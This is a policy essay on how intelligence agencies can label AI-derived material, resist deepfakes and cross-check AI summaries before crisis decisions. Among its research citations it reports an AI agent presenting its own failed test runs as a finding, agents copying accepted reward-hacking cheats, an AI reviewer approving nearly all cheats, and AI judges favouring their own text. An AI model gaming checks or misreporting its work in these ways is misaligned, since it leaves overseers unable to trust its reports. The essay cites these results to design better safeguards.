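*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, by the software company Babel Street, reproduces the standard's sample source description for generative AI. The sample begins "TalkXYZ platform was used, with the following prompt" and then gives the prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing's history with citations from National Geographic. A reader can learn a good deal from the prompt, but nothing in the sample indicates that anyone opened the articles or even confirmed that they exist.

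Another provision covers companies that resell other people's data. Pangea Research, a site on open-source methods, says the citation should identify who created or owns the original data, where it is hosted and what changes the reseller made. Without that information, two agencies could buy the same AI-processed feed from two companies and mistake it for two sources.

The standard covers public and commercial sources but not secret material, which is a large omission. It requires an analyst to document the prompt when a chatbot summarises newspaper articles, but not when it summarises intercepts. The chatbot behind the Chinese ship report drew on both kinds of source. ODNI could apply the standard's existing AI fields to classified sources.

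ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505 and signed three days before President Biden left office, partly fills that gap. It requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when data was "produced or substantially influenced by" the intelligence community's AI. This requirement is broader than the 2024 ban on unlabelled reports produced solely by AI, which very likely lapsed along with Biden's memorandum. Agencies must also keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable.

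The directive also has wide exceptions. Most of it does not apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An agency can also omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect its sources. The Trump administration made only technical amendments in 2025 and kept the duty to notify. But the directive's risk rules depend on the memorandum that President Trump has since replaced, so ODNI will probably have to revise the directive and could then drop or tighten the notice requirement.

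### Labels for machine work and mixed work

The clearest working example of such a notice is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's label for products made without human involvement. Breaking Defense reported that the label is a template around the product that includes the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). A small matrix shows whether a machine interpreted the image or handled its distribution. Software fills in the matrix from the product's data, so analysts don't have to remember to do it. Whitworth hoped that readers, up to the president, would use the label to judge the risk and perhaps ask more questions.

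The matrix usefully separates automatic delivery from automatic interpretation, since automatically delivering an image that a person has studied carries much less risk. But the agency would not release the template or its full text. The public description includes no model version, error rate or test results for the kind of target in the picture. A president who reads "machine-generated" knows to be careful, but not how careful to be. "In tests, this model reported trucks that were not there in one image out of 12" would be a better guide, if the agency has such a figure for similar terrain and weather.

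The label is also attached only to the image, so an officer who writes "imagery shows six trucks" in an email drops it, as the watch officer did. Whitworth described the label as a mark for wholly machine-made products, so it may not appear on one that an analyst glanced at for four seconds.

Most reports in the next few years will mix human and machine work. Debora Pfaff's June 2026 article on analysts and generative AI addresses this harder case by proposing "epistemic transparency" protocols, under which analysts would mark which parts came from AI and which from people, and describe the prompts they used. Pfaff also wants audit logs and reviews after mistakes, so that an agency can find out when an AI-derived judgement misled it. To improve analysts' thinking habits, the article recommends training in AI's weaknesses, firm requirements for dissent and alternative analysis, and the use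 of several models alongside human judgement so that analysts don't all drift towards one answer.

Pfaff's own argument that AI shapes how an analyst frames a problem before any conclusion appears suggests why the marking would be difficult. An analyst might ask a chatbot for five explanations of the missile unit's movements, reject four and write up the fifth without copying a word. The analyst would have written every sentence, so coloured highlighting of AI-written passages would show nothing, even though the chatbot had set the choices.

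The order of events is easier to record than authorship. If the software logs when an analyst first consulted the chatbot and first wrote down a judgement, a reviewer can see which came first. The full prompts would be more useful than a description of them, since people make their own questions sound better than they were. Some analysts will dislike that a supervisor can read every half-formed question they typed, and may stop asking naive ones. Agencies could limit that harm by opening the logs only when a report turns out to be important or wrong.

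### Images and recordings from outside

Agencies can keep records for material they handle themselves, but not for a real or fabricated video from a stranger that a leader sees on a phone before any analyst does.

In August 2026 President Trump shared an AI-generated video that appeared to show American forces bombing Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. Walker (2026) reports in *Trump Shares AI Video, Appearing to Falsely Claim US Bombed Iran’s Kharg* that it was not clear at first whether he believed it was real. A president can find out within minutes whether his own air force has bombed an island, but a fake video of Iranian missile launches would be harder to dismiss. Iranian officers, meanwhile, had to decide whether the president had just announced an attack.

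Some false videos consist mostly of real footage. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’ includes fake and old* (2026) found that clips circulating as American strikes on Iran included footage from Lebanon and Gaza, along with fabricated material. Software that looks for signs of AI would pass the old footage because it is a real recording of a different war.

Voices are just as easy to imitate. In 2025 somebody used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to try to get information from other officials, including three foreign ministers. The Lowy Institute treats the episode as a warning about anyone with access to nuclear controls.

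Content credentials are the best-developed technical defence. A camera that supports them computes a short digital fingerprint of each picture, attaches a statement of when and how it took the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches. Editing programs can add their own signed entries to record legitimate changes such as cropping.

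A valid signature proves that whoever held a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The photographer may still have staged the scene, pointed the camera at a screen or set the clock wrong. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could put a valid signature on a picture from elsewhere.

A missing signature is weak evidence that a picture or video is fake. Many phones and cameras do not sign their pictures, many apps strip the signature when a user uploads a file, and a screenshot removes it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 clips from a war zone are fake and unsigned, and only 2 per cent of the genuine ones are signed. Of the 990 unsigned clips, 500 are fake, so the lack of a signature raises the chance that a clip is fake from 50 per cent to only 50.5 per cent.

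By contrast, if an agency's own drones signed 99 per cent of their genuine images, the same calculation would put the chance that an unsigned image was fake at 99 per cent. Agencies therefore have good reason to sign everything their own equipment collects, because a missing signature would then be alarming. They should expect much less from credentials on a bystander's video.

Treating unsigned footage as suspect would also help anyone who wanted to deny a real event. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that generative AI lets every side in a war replace documented reality with permanent doubt. Their article opens with the American strike on a school in Minab on 28 February 2026. If a resident films the aftermath of such a strike on an old phone, the video will have no signature, and a government that wants to dismiss it can cite the missing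 signature. Analysts would have to authenticate the video more slowly, by matching buildings, shadows and other witnesses' videos.

In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Erin Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that an American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without consulting anybody, and that a missile can reach its target within half an hour. Officials trying to confirm a warning of attack may look at social media and foreign news as well as satellites. A deepfake seen at that moment might persuade a leader that a Russian missile test was the start of a war.

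A fake video alone is unlikely to start a nuclear war, because it would not make radars and infrared satellites show missiles. Dumbacher's scenario is most plausible when a real event, such as a test or exercise, makes the fake believable. Her remedies include better tracking of AI-derived information, a standard way of telling policymakers when data is synthetic or augmented, and a rule that participants in critical conference calls consider only "verified and unaltered data". Software processes every radar signal before anyone sees it, so the rule would have to define "unaltered" carefully.

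She also suggests that intelligence staff might get a fixed period to validate the information behind a nuclear decision. For a first strike this seems clearly right, since no missiles are on their way and the president loses little by waiting. If an attack may be under way, the period would have to fit inside the few minutes available. Dumbacher argues that accuracy should still come before speed, because the United States could retaliate after absorbing an attack. A president told that missiles were 20 minutes from Washington might find that hard to accept.

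### Whether readers make use of labels

A label helps only if it changes what the reader does, and experiments on the general public give mixed results. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label reading "false". The AI label therefore made people a little more doubtful but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

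In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, which moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

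Warnings about fake video can also fail with people who believe them. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky report three experiments, each with roughly 200 people, in which participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a misdeed. Many who believed a warning that the video was fake still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

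None of these participants was a president who could question a briefer, and none would have been held accountable for a mistake. Experienced readers of intelligence may do better, but no public experiment appears to have tested AI labels on them. An agency could run one cheaply by giving officials the same assessments with and without a label and counting how many asked for the evidence.

Partial labelling can also mislead leaders. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found in a study of more than 5,000 people that warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked false ones look more accurate. If the imagery agency labels its machine-made products and other agencies do not, a president may trust an unlabelled chatbot draft more than if no agency used labels.

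Labelling everything makes the labels less useful. Mesch (2025) reported in *NRO deputy* that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, plans to use AI in all its mission areas. If every satellite picture has the same AI label, the president will learn nothing from it about any particular picture. Medicine has long had a similar problem with drug safety alerts. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the alerts.

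Supporters of labels usually reply that a warning should require the reader to do something. The best evidence that this works, and that it can do harm, also comes from hospitals. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom et al., 2010) reports a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. When the software almost completely blocked orders for a dangerous pair of drugs, clinicians gave up the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

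Visible labels should be rare, appearing only when AI has supplied a fact or judgement that the conclusion depends on and nobody has confirmed it. The label should put a specific action on hold, such as an order to board a ship, until a named person has looked at the evidence, but this check should never delay a warning of incoming missiles. Routine uses, such as a translation that a linguist has since checked against the recording, can be noted in the underlying record without a label.

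Software can keep the underlying provenance records all year at little cost, so a crisis declaration would only need to turn on the labels that block an action.

### Protecting secret sources

A more detailed provenance record would expose more about how the intelligence was collected if it leaked. The record for the missile call might include the tapped telephone line, the officer's name and the fact that American software can recognise his voice. If he learned this, the officer would change telephones, and American intelligence would miss his next call.

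Directive 206 lets analysts omit endnote details that would raise the report's classification, as long as a cleared reader can still find the source in a suitable system. It also anticipates using readers' digital credentials to determine which cited material they can open. The same approach would work for AI. The agency that collected the call would keep the full record, while the leader's copy would include a number, the general type of source, AI's part in the work and the name of an official who had seen the full record.

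A leader also needs to know when two reports share an origin. An agency can usually disclose that without disclosing the origin. For example, telling a leader that a report rests on the same photograph as yesterday's army report reveals little about the satellite that took it. Disclosing a shared human source may reveal too much, because a reader who knows that two reports came from one person can compare them and perhaps work out who had access to the information in both. In that case, a small group of cleared officials from outside the collecting agency could compare the full records and tell the briefer how many separate sources there are.

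Directive 505's exception is harder to justify in its present form, because it lets an agency hide the use of AI altogether. Disclosing that a chatbot summarised a report seldom exposes a source. If disclosing that a machine recognised one officer's voice might do so, the agency could withhold that detail and still disclose that a machine picked out and translated the call.

Keeping provenance records creates a security risk, because a single database linking every judgement to its sources would be among the most valuable things a foreign spy could steal. Each agency should therefore hold its own records and answer queries about individual numbers, although this is slower than using one shared system.

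Too much secrecy also creates a risk. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the Virginia conference that many policymakers neither understand nor care about intelligence tradecraft. According to NSDPI, she also said they may turn to their own chatbots as trusted advisers when they cannot see what lies behind a conclusion. Those chatbots' answers would have no provenance record, so it is worth disclosing a little more about a source than the collecting agency would like.

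## Mandatory cross-checks of AI summaries

A briefer can learn from a provenance record that a chatbot condensed forty documents into one page, but not whether the page is accurate. Somebody has to check that by comparing the page with something else. A rule that required only "a cross-check" would let staff choose the easiest comparison, which misses some of the most dangerous errors.

### Four checks and the errors they catch

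The easiest check is to trace each claim to its source by opening the cited document and finding the passage. According to *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), an American analyst can check an AI tool this way only if the tool cites its sources, marks the words it took directly from them, and separates facts from characterisations. McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, gives the example of a suspect who drives through red lights and the wrong way up a one-way street. A summary that mentions only "evasive" driving replaces those facts with an interpretation. Similarly, if the page states that the missile unit "moved evasively towards its launch positions", someone who traced the claim might find that its trucks had turned off the main road twice, perhaps to avoid a weak bridge.

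Tracing each sentence of a summary to its source catches invented claims and many lost caveats, such as a dropped "possibly". It cannot catch omissions, such as a call in which an officer cancelled an exercise, because the summary contains no sentence to trace. It also cannot detect that an accurately quoted document is forged.

The next check is a second AI model, which receives the forty documents and the summary and lists unsupported claims and missing facts. It can catch some omissions, but only if it has the documents. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared AI judges with and without the source text, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The worst judge with the source scored 0.775 and the best without it scored 0.587, so asking another chatbot to check a summary without the documents is only a little better than guessing.

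In a far more labor-intensive check, a person reads the sources and writes down the main points before seeing the AI's summary, then compares the two. The order matters because someone who reads the summary first will tend to look for what it mentions. This is the best check for omissions and for a slanted selection, in which every fact is true but together they mislead. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) gives a financial example in which calling the same result an earnings surprise or a regulatory risk changes its meaning, even when the sources support each fact. In a military summary, the choice might be between "exercise" and "deployment".

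The most demanding check is to get separate evidence from another sensor or agency. If the forty documents all rest on one agent's mistaken report, even a careful reader may repeat the mistake. A new radar image of the road might expose it, but the satellite may not pass over for hours. Another agency's report doesn't help if it came from the same agent.

The table gives a rough judgement of how often each check would catch each kind of error.

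| Error | Tracing claims | Second AI with the sources | Human who reads the sources first | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | Usually | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Omitted fact | No | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Lost caveat | Usually | Sometimes | Usually | Rarely |
| False source | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually |
| Slanted selection | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes |

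A useful rule would name the check that each kind of decision requires. It could require at least tracing for any summary that goes to a leader, and also separate evidence before an irreversible action, such as the planned boarding of the Chinese ship.

### How often AI summaries are wrong

No intelligence agency appears to have published an error rate for its AI summaries, so the best evidence comes from news and science.

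*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent audit. It covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles, produced by the AI tools in three web browsers. A language model compared each sentence with the original article. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8 per cent of sentences, contradicted 2.5 per cent, and could neither confirm nor refute something in the remaining 14.7 per cent.

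Those rates are per sentence, but a leader reads whole summaries. The 90 summaries the researchers examined more closely had nearly ten sentences each. If contradictions were scattered at random, about 22 per cent of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in bad summaries. Many of the contradictions would also be trivial.

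Xia and colleagues found that most inaccuracies were loose wording or added background. Added background is fairly harmless in news, but a reader of an intelligence summary could mistake the model's general knowledge for something from an intercept. The tools also changed the tone, reducing the anger in 56.1 per cent of angry articles and introducing fear into summaries of 11.7 per cent of articles that had none. A calmer summary may suit a newspaper reader, but a general's anger may be the most important part of an intercepted call.

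Human judges have been harsher. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists assessed about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent. The gap exists partly because they judged whole answers and counted poor sourcing and missing context as well as false statements.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, also tested answers rather than summaries. They asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. The best four got more than 90 per cent right when choosing from five options, though the best systems lost 11 to 13 per cent when answering in their own words. When the researchers included a false premise in the question, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 per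 cent. A staff officer who asks "Why did the unit fuel its missiles last night?" may get a fluent explanation even if the unit did not fuel them.

Over 70 per cent of the chatbots' errors came from finding the wrong source or none. Once they had the right article, they nearly always extracted the right answer. Tracing an answer to its cited article would often miss these errors, because the two may match. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. An agency that works mainly on foreign-language material should worry more about that result than about the average.

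Studies of scientific summaries provide the best evidence on lost caveats. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. The odds of a summary making a broader claim than the research supported were nearly five times as high for AI as for humans. For example, "the drug helped these patients" might become "the drug helps patients". In an intelligence summary, "the officers discussed moving" might similarly become "the unit is moving". *Faithful by Design* (2026) found that unsupported claims were the main failure in AI summaries of clinical trials, and that selective reporting was rarer. But one person scored all 51 pairs of summaries, so the ranking is tentative.

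News and scientific articles are easier to summarise than intelligence in most ways. Their writers want readers to understand them, and the browser audit used one complete article at a time. A crisis summary may combine forty fragments that contradict each other, and an adversary may have written some of them to deceive. But an agency can limit its tool to documents it has chosen, which removes some of the search errors. The published rates can't show which effect is larger.

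An agency could measure its own rate of serious errors in an ordinary month by having analysts check 200 randomly chosen summaries against their sources. If ten contained serious errors, the true rate would probably be between about 3 and 9 per cent. This would be accurate enough to plan with, although a crisis might bring harder material.

### What a second check adds

When two checks follow each other, the proportion of errors that survive depends on whether the checks miss the same ones:

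Share of summaries with an uncaught error = e × m1 × P(second check misses, given that the first missed)

Here e is the share of summaries with a serious error, and m1 is the share of those errors that the first check misses. Suppose e is 5 per cent and m1 is 20 per cent. Of 1,000 summaries, 50 contain a serious error and ten of those get past the first check. If the second check also misses 20 per cent, independently of the first, two bad summaries reach the leader, or 0.2 per cent of the total. If the two checks tend to miss the same errors, so that the second misses 60 per cent of those the first missed, six reach the leader, or 0.6 per cent.

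A second check on AI summaries adds less protection than it seems to if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. These are called correlated errors. Suppose there are 50 bad summaries and each check misses 10 of them, or 20 per cent. If the checks' mistakes were independent, the second check would be expected to miss two of the 10 that the first missed. If their mistakes are correlated, it might miss six of those 10 and only four of the 40 that the first caught, which is still 20 per cent overall. An agency that tested the checks separately would get the same result in both cases, and would wrongly expect two bad summaries to get through instead of six. To find the real number, it has to run both checks on the same set of known errors and count those that neither catches.

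The calculation also needs repeating for each kind of error. If 2 per cent of summaries omit something vital, tracing misses all of these omissions. A second model that missed 60 per cent of them would leave 1.2 per cent of summaries with a serious omission, twice the total in the worse case above.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

The 60 per cent figure is invented, but measurements of AI models suggest it is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of short texts, asking whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to what a checker does when it compares a claim with its source. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. Together, the models supplied about as much information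 as two independent judges. The comparable figure for human annotators was nearly six, which supports paying for a human check.

Kohli's results also give a rough estimate of the last term in the formula. If two checkers have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). The nine models were wrong on about 32 per cent of pairs, with an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 59 per cent. With the illustrative miss rate of 20 per cent and the same correlation, the chance would be 51 per cent, and about 0.5 per cent of summaries would have an uncaught error.

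The estimate could be too high for ordinary claims, because a third of Kohli's pairs were those people disagreed on most, and an answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 people had chosen. But crisis reporting also contains many ambiguous sentences.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer to measuring the term directly. The researchers gave three language models 84 items that an AI judge had got wrong with high confidence. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts (87 per cent), compared with about 121 expected. At that rate, a second AI check would catch only about one in seven of the errors that the first had missed. The 87 per cent figure is not typical because the sample consisted of confident errors, but staff are also least likely to question a checker that sounds sure.

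Buying the second model from another company gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Having the same developer raised agreement by only two to seven percentage points, depending on the questions. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Pfaff's advice to use several models alongside human judgement is sound only if staff do not treat the models' agreement as confirmation.

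An agency can't solve the problem by letting many models vote, either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A lone dissenting answer may be right about something important, so a person should review the disagreement before the agency accepts the majority answer.

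Intelligence assessments often involve forecasts, and the models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, including geopolitical ones. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster will give a low probability to an unlikely event that then happens, but Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. All three models also tended to overestimate how likely events were, so two models that both predict an attack may share a bias towards alarm. These were older models, and nobody has published the same test on the current ones.

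Models may also overlook the same small mistakes. In one set of news summaries, *Averaging Bias* (2026) found that people identified 28 per cent as mixing accurate and inaccurate sentences, while AI judges identified only 14 per cent. The human figure comes from about 25 summaries, and on other datasets AI judges identified such mixtures more often than people did.

A second AI check is still worth having when it costs almost nothing, since reducing bad summaries from ten in 1,000 to six is an improvement. It might help more if the second model didn't see the summary and instead listed the ten most important facts in the documents. Staff could then check whether the summary included them.

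### AI checkers that favour AI work

An AI checker may also be biased towards text like its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models grading news summaries scored their own above those by other models and by people, even when human judges rated the summaries equally good. Kim and colleagues also found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

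If the same holds for intelligence, an agency should not use AI to decide between an AI summary and a human reader's notes. The checker could favour the AI summary even when the human had noticed an omission. Removing the authors' names may not help, because the model may respond to the style. Limiting the checker to narrow questions, such as whether document 17 supports sentence four, and having a person choose between the two accounts would be safer.

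An earlier report on the same project, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so that 22 per cent of its test runs could not return any answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A checker that could not open one database might similarly conclude that there was "no evidence of movement". Its report should therefore list every document and database that it failed to read.

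Agencies may soon have teams of AI agents that summarise and check each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how such agents pick up cheating. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which only forbidden code could pass. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

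In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. The shared record nearly always labelled the cheat as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one there went on to cheat. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent.

A comparable loophole in intelligence work would be a checker that passed any sentence with a citation. One agent might attach a loosely related document to an unsupported claim, and the others might copy the method once it had worked. Nobody has tested this on summaries, and Vaid's tasks were all in programming. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

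The experiments suggest some simple precautions. An agency could delete rejected summaries from its agents' shared record, since labelling them "rejected" is not enough, and keep copies that only investigators can read. It could also start a fresh agent for each summary. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70 per cent of new problems in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had started with an empty record.

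### What false missile warnings teach

Missile warning officers have dealt with high-confidence warnings from machines for decades, and they have a clear rule for confirming them. The United States looks for evidence from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a practice called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Ground-based radars detect the missile some minutes later, when it rises above their horizon. Sunlight might set off a false alarm from the satellite, and a flock of birds might set one off from the radar, but neither is likely to affect both at the same time and in a way that fits one missile's path.

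The false alarm of November 1979, when exercise data entered the live warning system, ended after officers checked the sensor data. In another false alarm, on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers did not fit a plausible attack, the displays at different command posts did not match, and the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip that had been putting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained zeros.

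The sensors had worked properly both times, and the errors arose in the equipment that combined or passed on their data. A second display fed by that equipment could have repeated the false attack, so officers had to bypass it. Similarly, a colleague's summary from the same AI tool could repeat an error in the first, so a desk officer who doubts a summary has to check it against the original documents.

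AI could weaken this protection in missile warning itself. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to combine data from several sensors so that officers get fewer false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. Both would be valuable, but if one model merges the satellite and radar data into a single picture, its error could look like agreement between two sensors. Officers would need to keep seeing each sensor's data separately.

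In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov could not confirm the Soviet satellites' report of incoming missiles, because ground radars could not yet have seen them. The radars later detected nothing, and his doubts proved right. But a rule should not depend on the duty officer having judgment as good as his. If the attack had been real, the same doubts would have delayed the warning.

Written assessments are harder to confirm than missile launches. A missile gives off heat and reflects radar, whereas an intention to attack has no physical signature. If working radars detect nothing where a missile should be, there is almost certainly no missile. But a second agency may have no report of fuelling only because it has nobody near the base.

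An adversary can also falsify several kinds of intelligence at once. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade the Germans that the main invasion would come at Calais. A German analyst who demanded confirmation from photographs, intercepts and spies could have found it in all three. For a written assessment, "two kinds of source" should therefore mean two sources that the same adversary could not easily have controlled, though whether two sources meet that test is a matter of judgement.

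The cross-check rule works best for the physical facts in an assessment. For example, two sensors can show whether trucks left a base, but not why they left.

### Paying someone to disagree

When people agree on the facts but not on what they mean, another sensor is little help, so some agencies have tried to make it someone's job to disagree. Israel is the best-known example. In October 1973, its military intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing but still believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had better long-range weapons. A junior officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers in the days before the attack warning that Egypt's supposed exercise could be cover for a war. His superior did not pass them on.

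After the war, military intelligence set up a review department to argue against its own assessments. It is nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary". In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, describes a staff of experienced officers whom other analysts respect, and whose papers go directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. This direct route would have solved Siman-Tov's problem. But the department still existed on 7 October 2023, when the Hamas attack surprised Israel. That failure shows that a permanent devil's advocate can't guarantee against surprise, though it doesn't prove the department useless, since nobody can count the mistakes it prevented.

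Colleagues will probably learn to discount someone whose job is to object, and experiments offer some support for this. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that members who really disagreed prompted more original thinking in their groups than members who had been told to disagree. Assigned dissent can still be better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups of MBA students made better recommendations with a devil's advocate than when they sought consensus. Students with a business case have much less at stake than intelligence officers, so neither result applies directly to intelligence work.

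Structured techniques, which make analysts follow set steps, have a weaker record than their popularity suggests. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists several explanations, marks which evidence conflicts with each, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested it with 50 intelligence analysts and found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The technique may even have made their judgements less consistent.

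In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no set method. A simpler procedure, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61 per cent. The task was artificial, with known probabilities, but the procedure is easy enough to try on real problems.

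For the missile unit, a manager could ask five analysts to write down how likely an attack is before they see the AI summary or hear each other's views. The leader would get the average and the range. If four said 10 per cent and one said 70, the briefer should bring that one analyst to the meeting, because someone who expects an attack will argue the case better than someone assigned to argue it.

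## Speed and workload: whether crisis staff would keep to the rules

A manager can get separate written estimates from five analysts only if all five have time to think. In a crisis, perhaps none of them will, and the AI summary will already be on their screens.

### Why staff lean on AI more in a crisis

Suppose a desk officer normally receives 200 items a day and spends two minutes on each, which takes just under seven hours. When a crisis starts, agencies point more satellites and listening posts at the region, and 1,000 items arrive. Reading them all would take 33 hours, so the officer can either rely on a summary or leave most of them unread. Some of the extra volume comes from AI. The Cipher Brief warns that if some stages of intelligence work are modernised before others, faster collection could overwhelm coordination.

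Staff also get tired, and tired people skip steps. Dai and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance*, tracked hand hygiene among 4,157 caregivers in 35 American hospitals. Compliance fell by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift, and the drop was larger when the work was more intense. Checking a summary against forty documents takes far longer than cleaning one's hands, so a tired analyst will be more tempted to skip it.

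Military staff are also under orders to adopt AI quickly. In the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. An officer who has worked under that instruction for a year, and then receives a crisis rule to slow down, may reasonably wonder which of the two the commander wants followed.

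AI could in principle give people more time to check. Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, used to hope it would, but about three months into the Iran war he told a Council on Foreign Relations panel, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, that he was no longer sure because the pressure to do more had become so intense. He added that in every American conflict, staff work through the planned targets for about two weeks and then start facing demands to find more.

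### What experiments found about trust under load

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the older research and concluded that people monitor a machine poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not fix it.

In a 1993 experiment, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People whose only job was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures. On this evidence, a summarising tool that is nearly always right is most dangerous when its user has two other jobs to do, as most crisis staff do.

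*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, but the middle group resembles staff whom an agency reassigns from other desks in an emergency and introduces to its tools in an hour.

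In the Wharton study of "cognitive surrender", Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who answered reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and could consult a chatbot. The researchers secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right. In the first experiment, its correct answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and its wrong ones lowered it by 15. The second experiment added a deadline. Correct chatbot answers offset some of the accuracy people lost to time pressure, while wrong ones reduced accuracy with or without the deadline.

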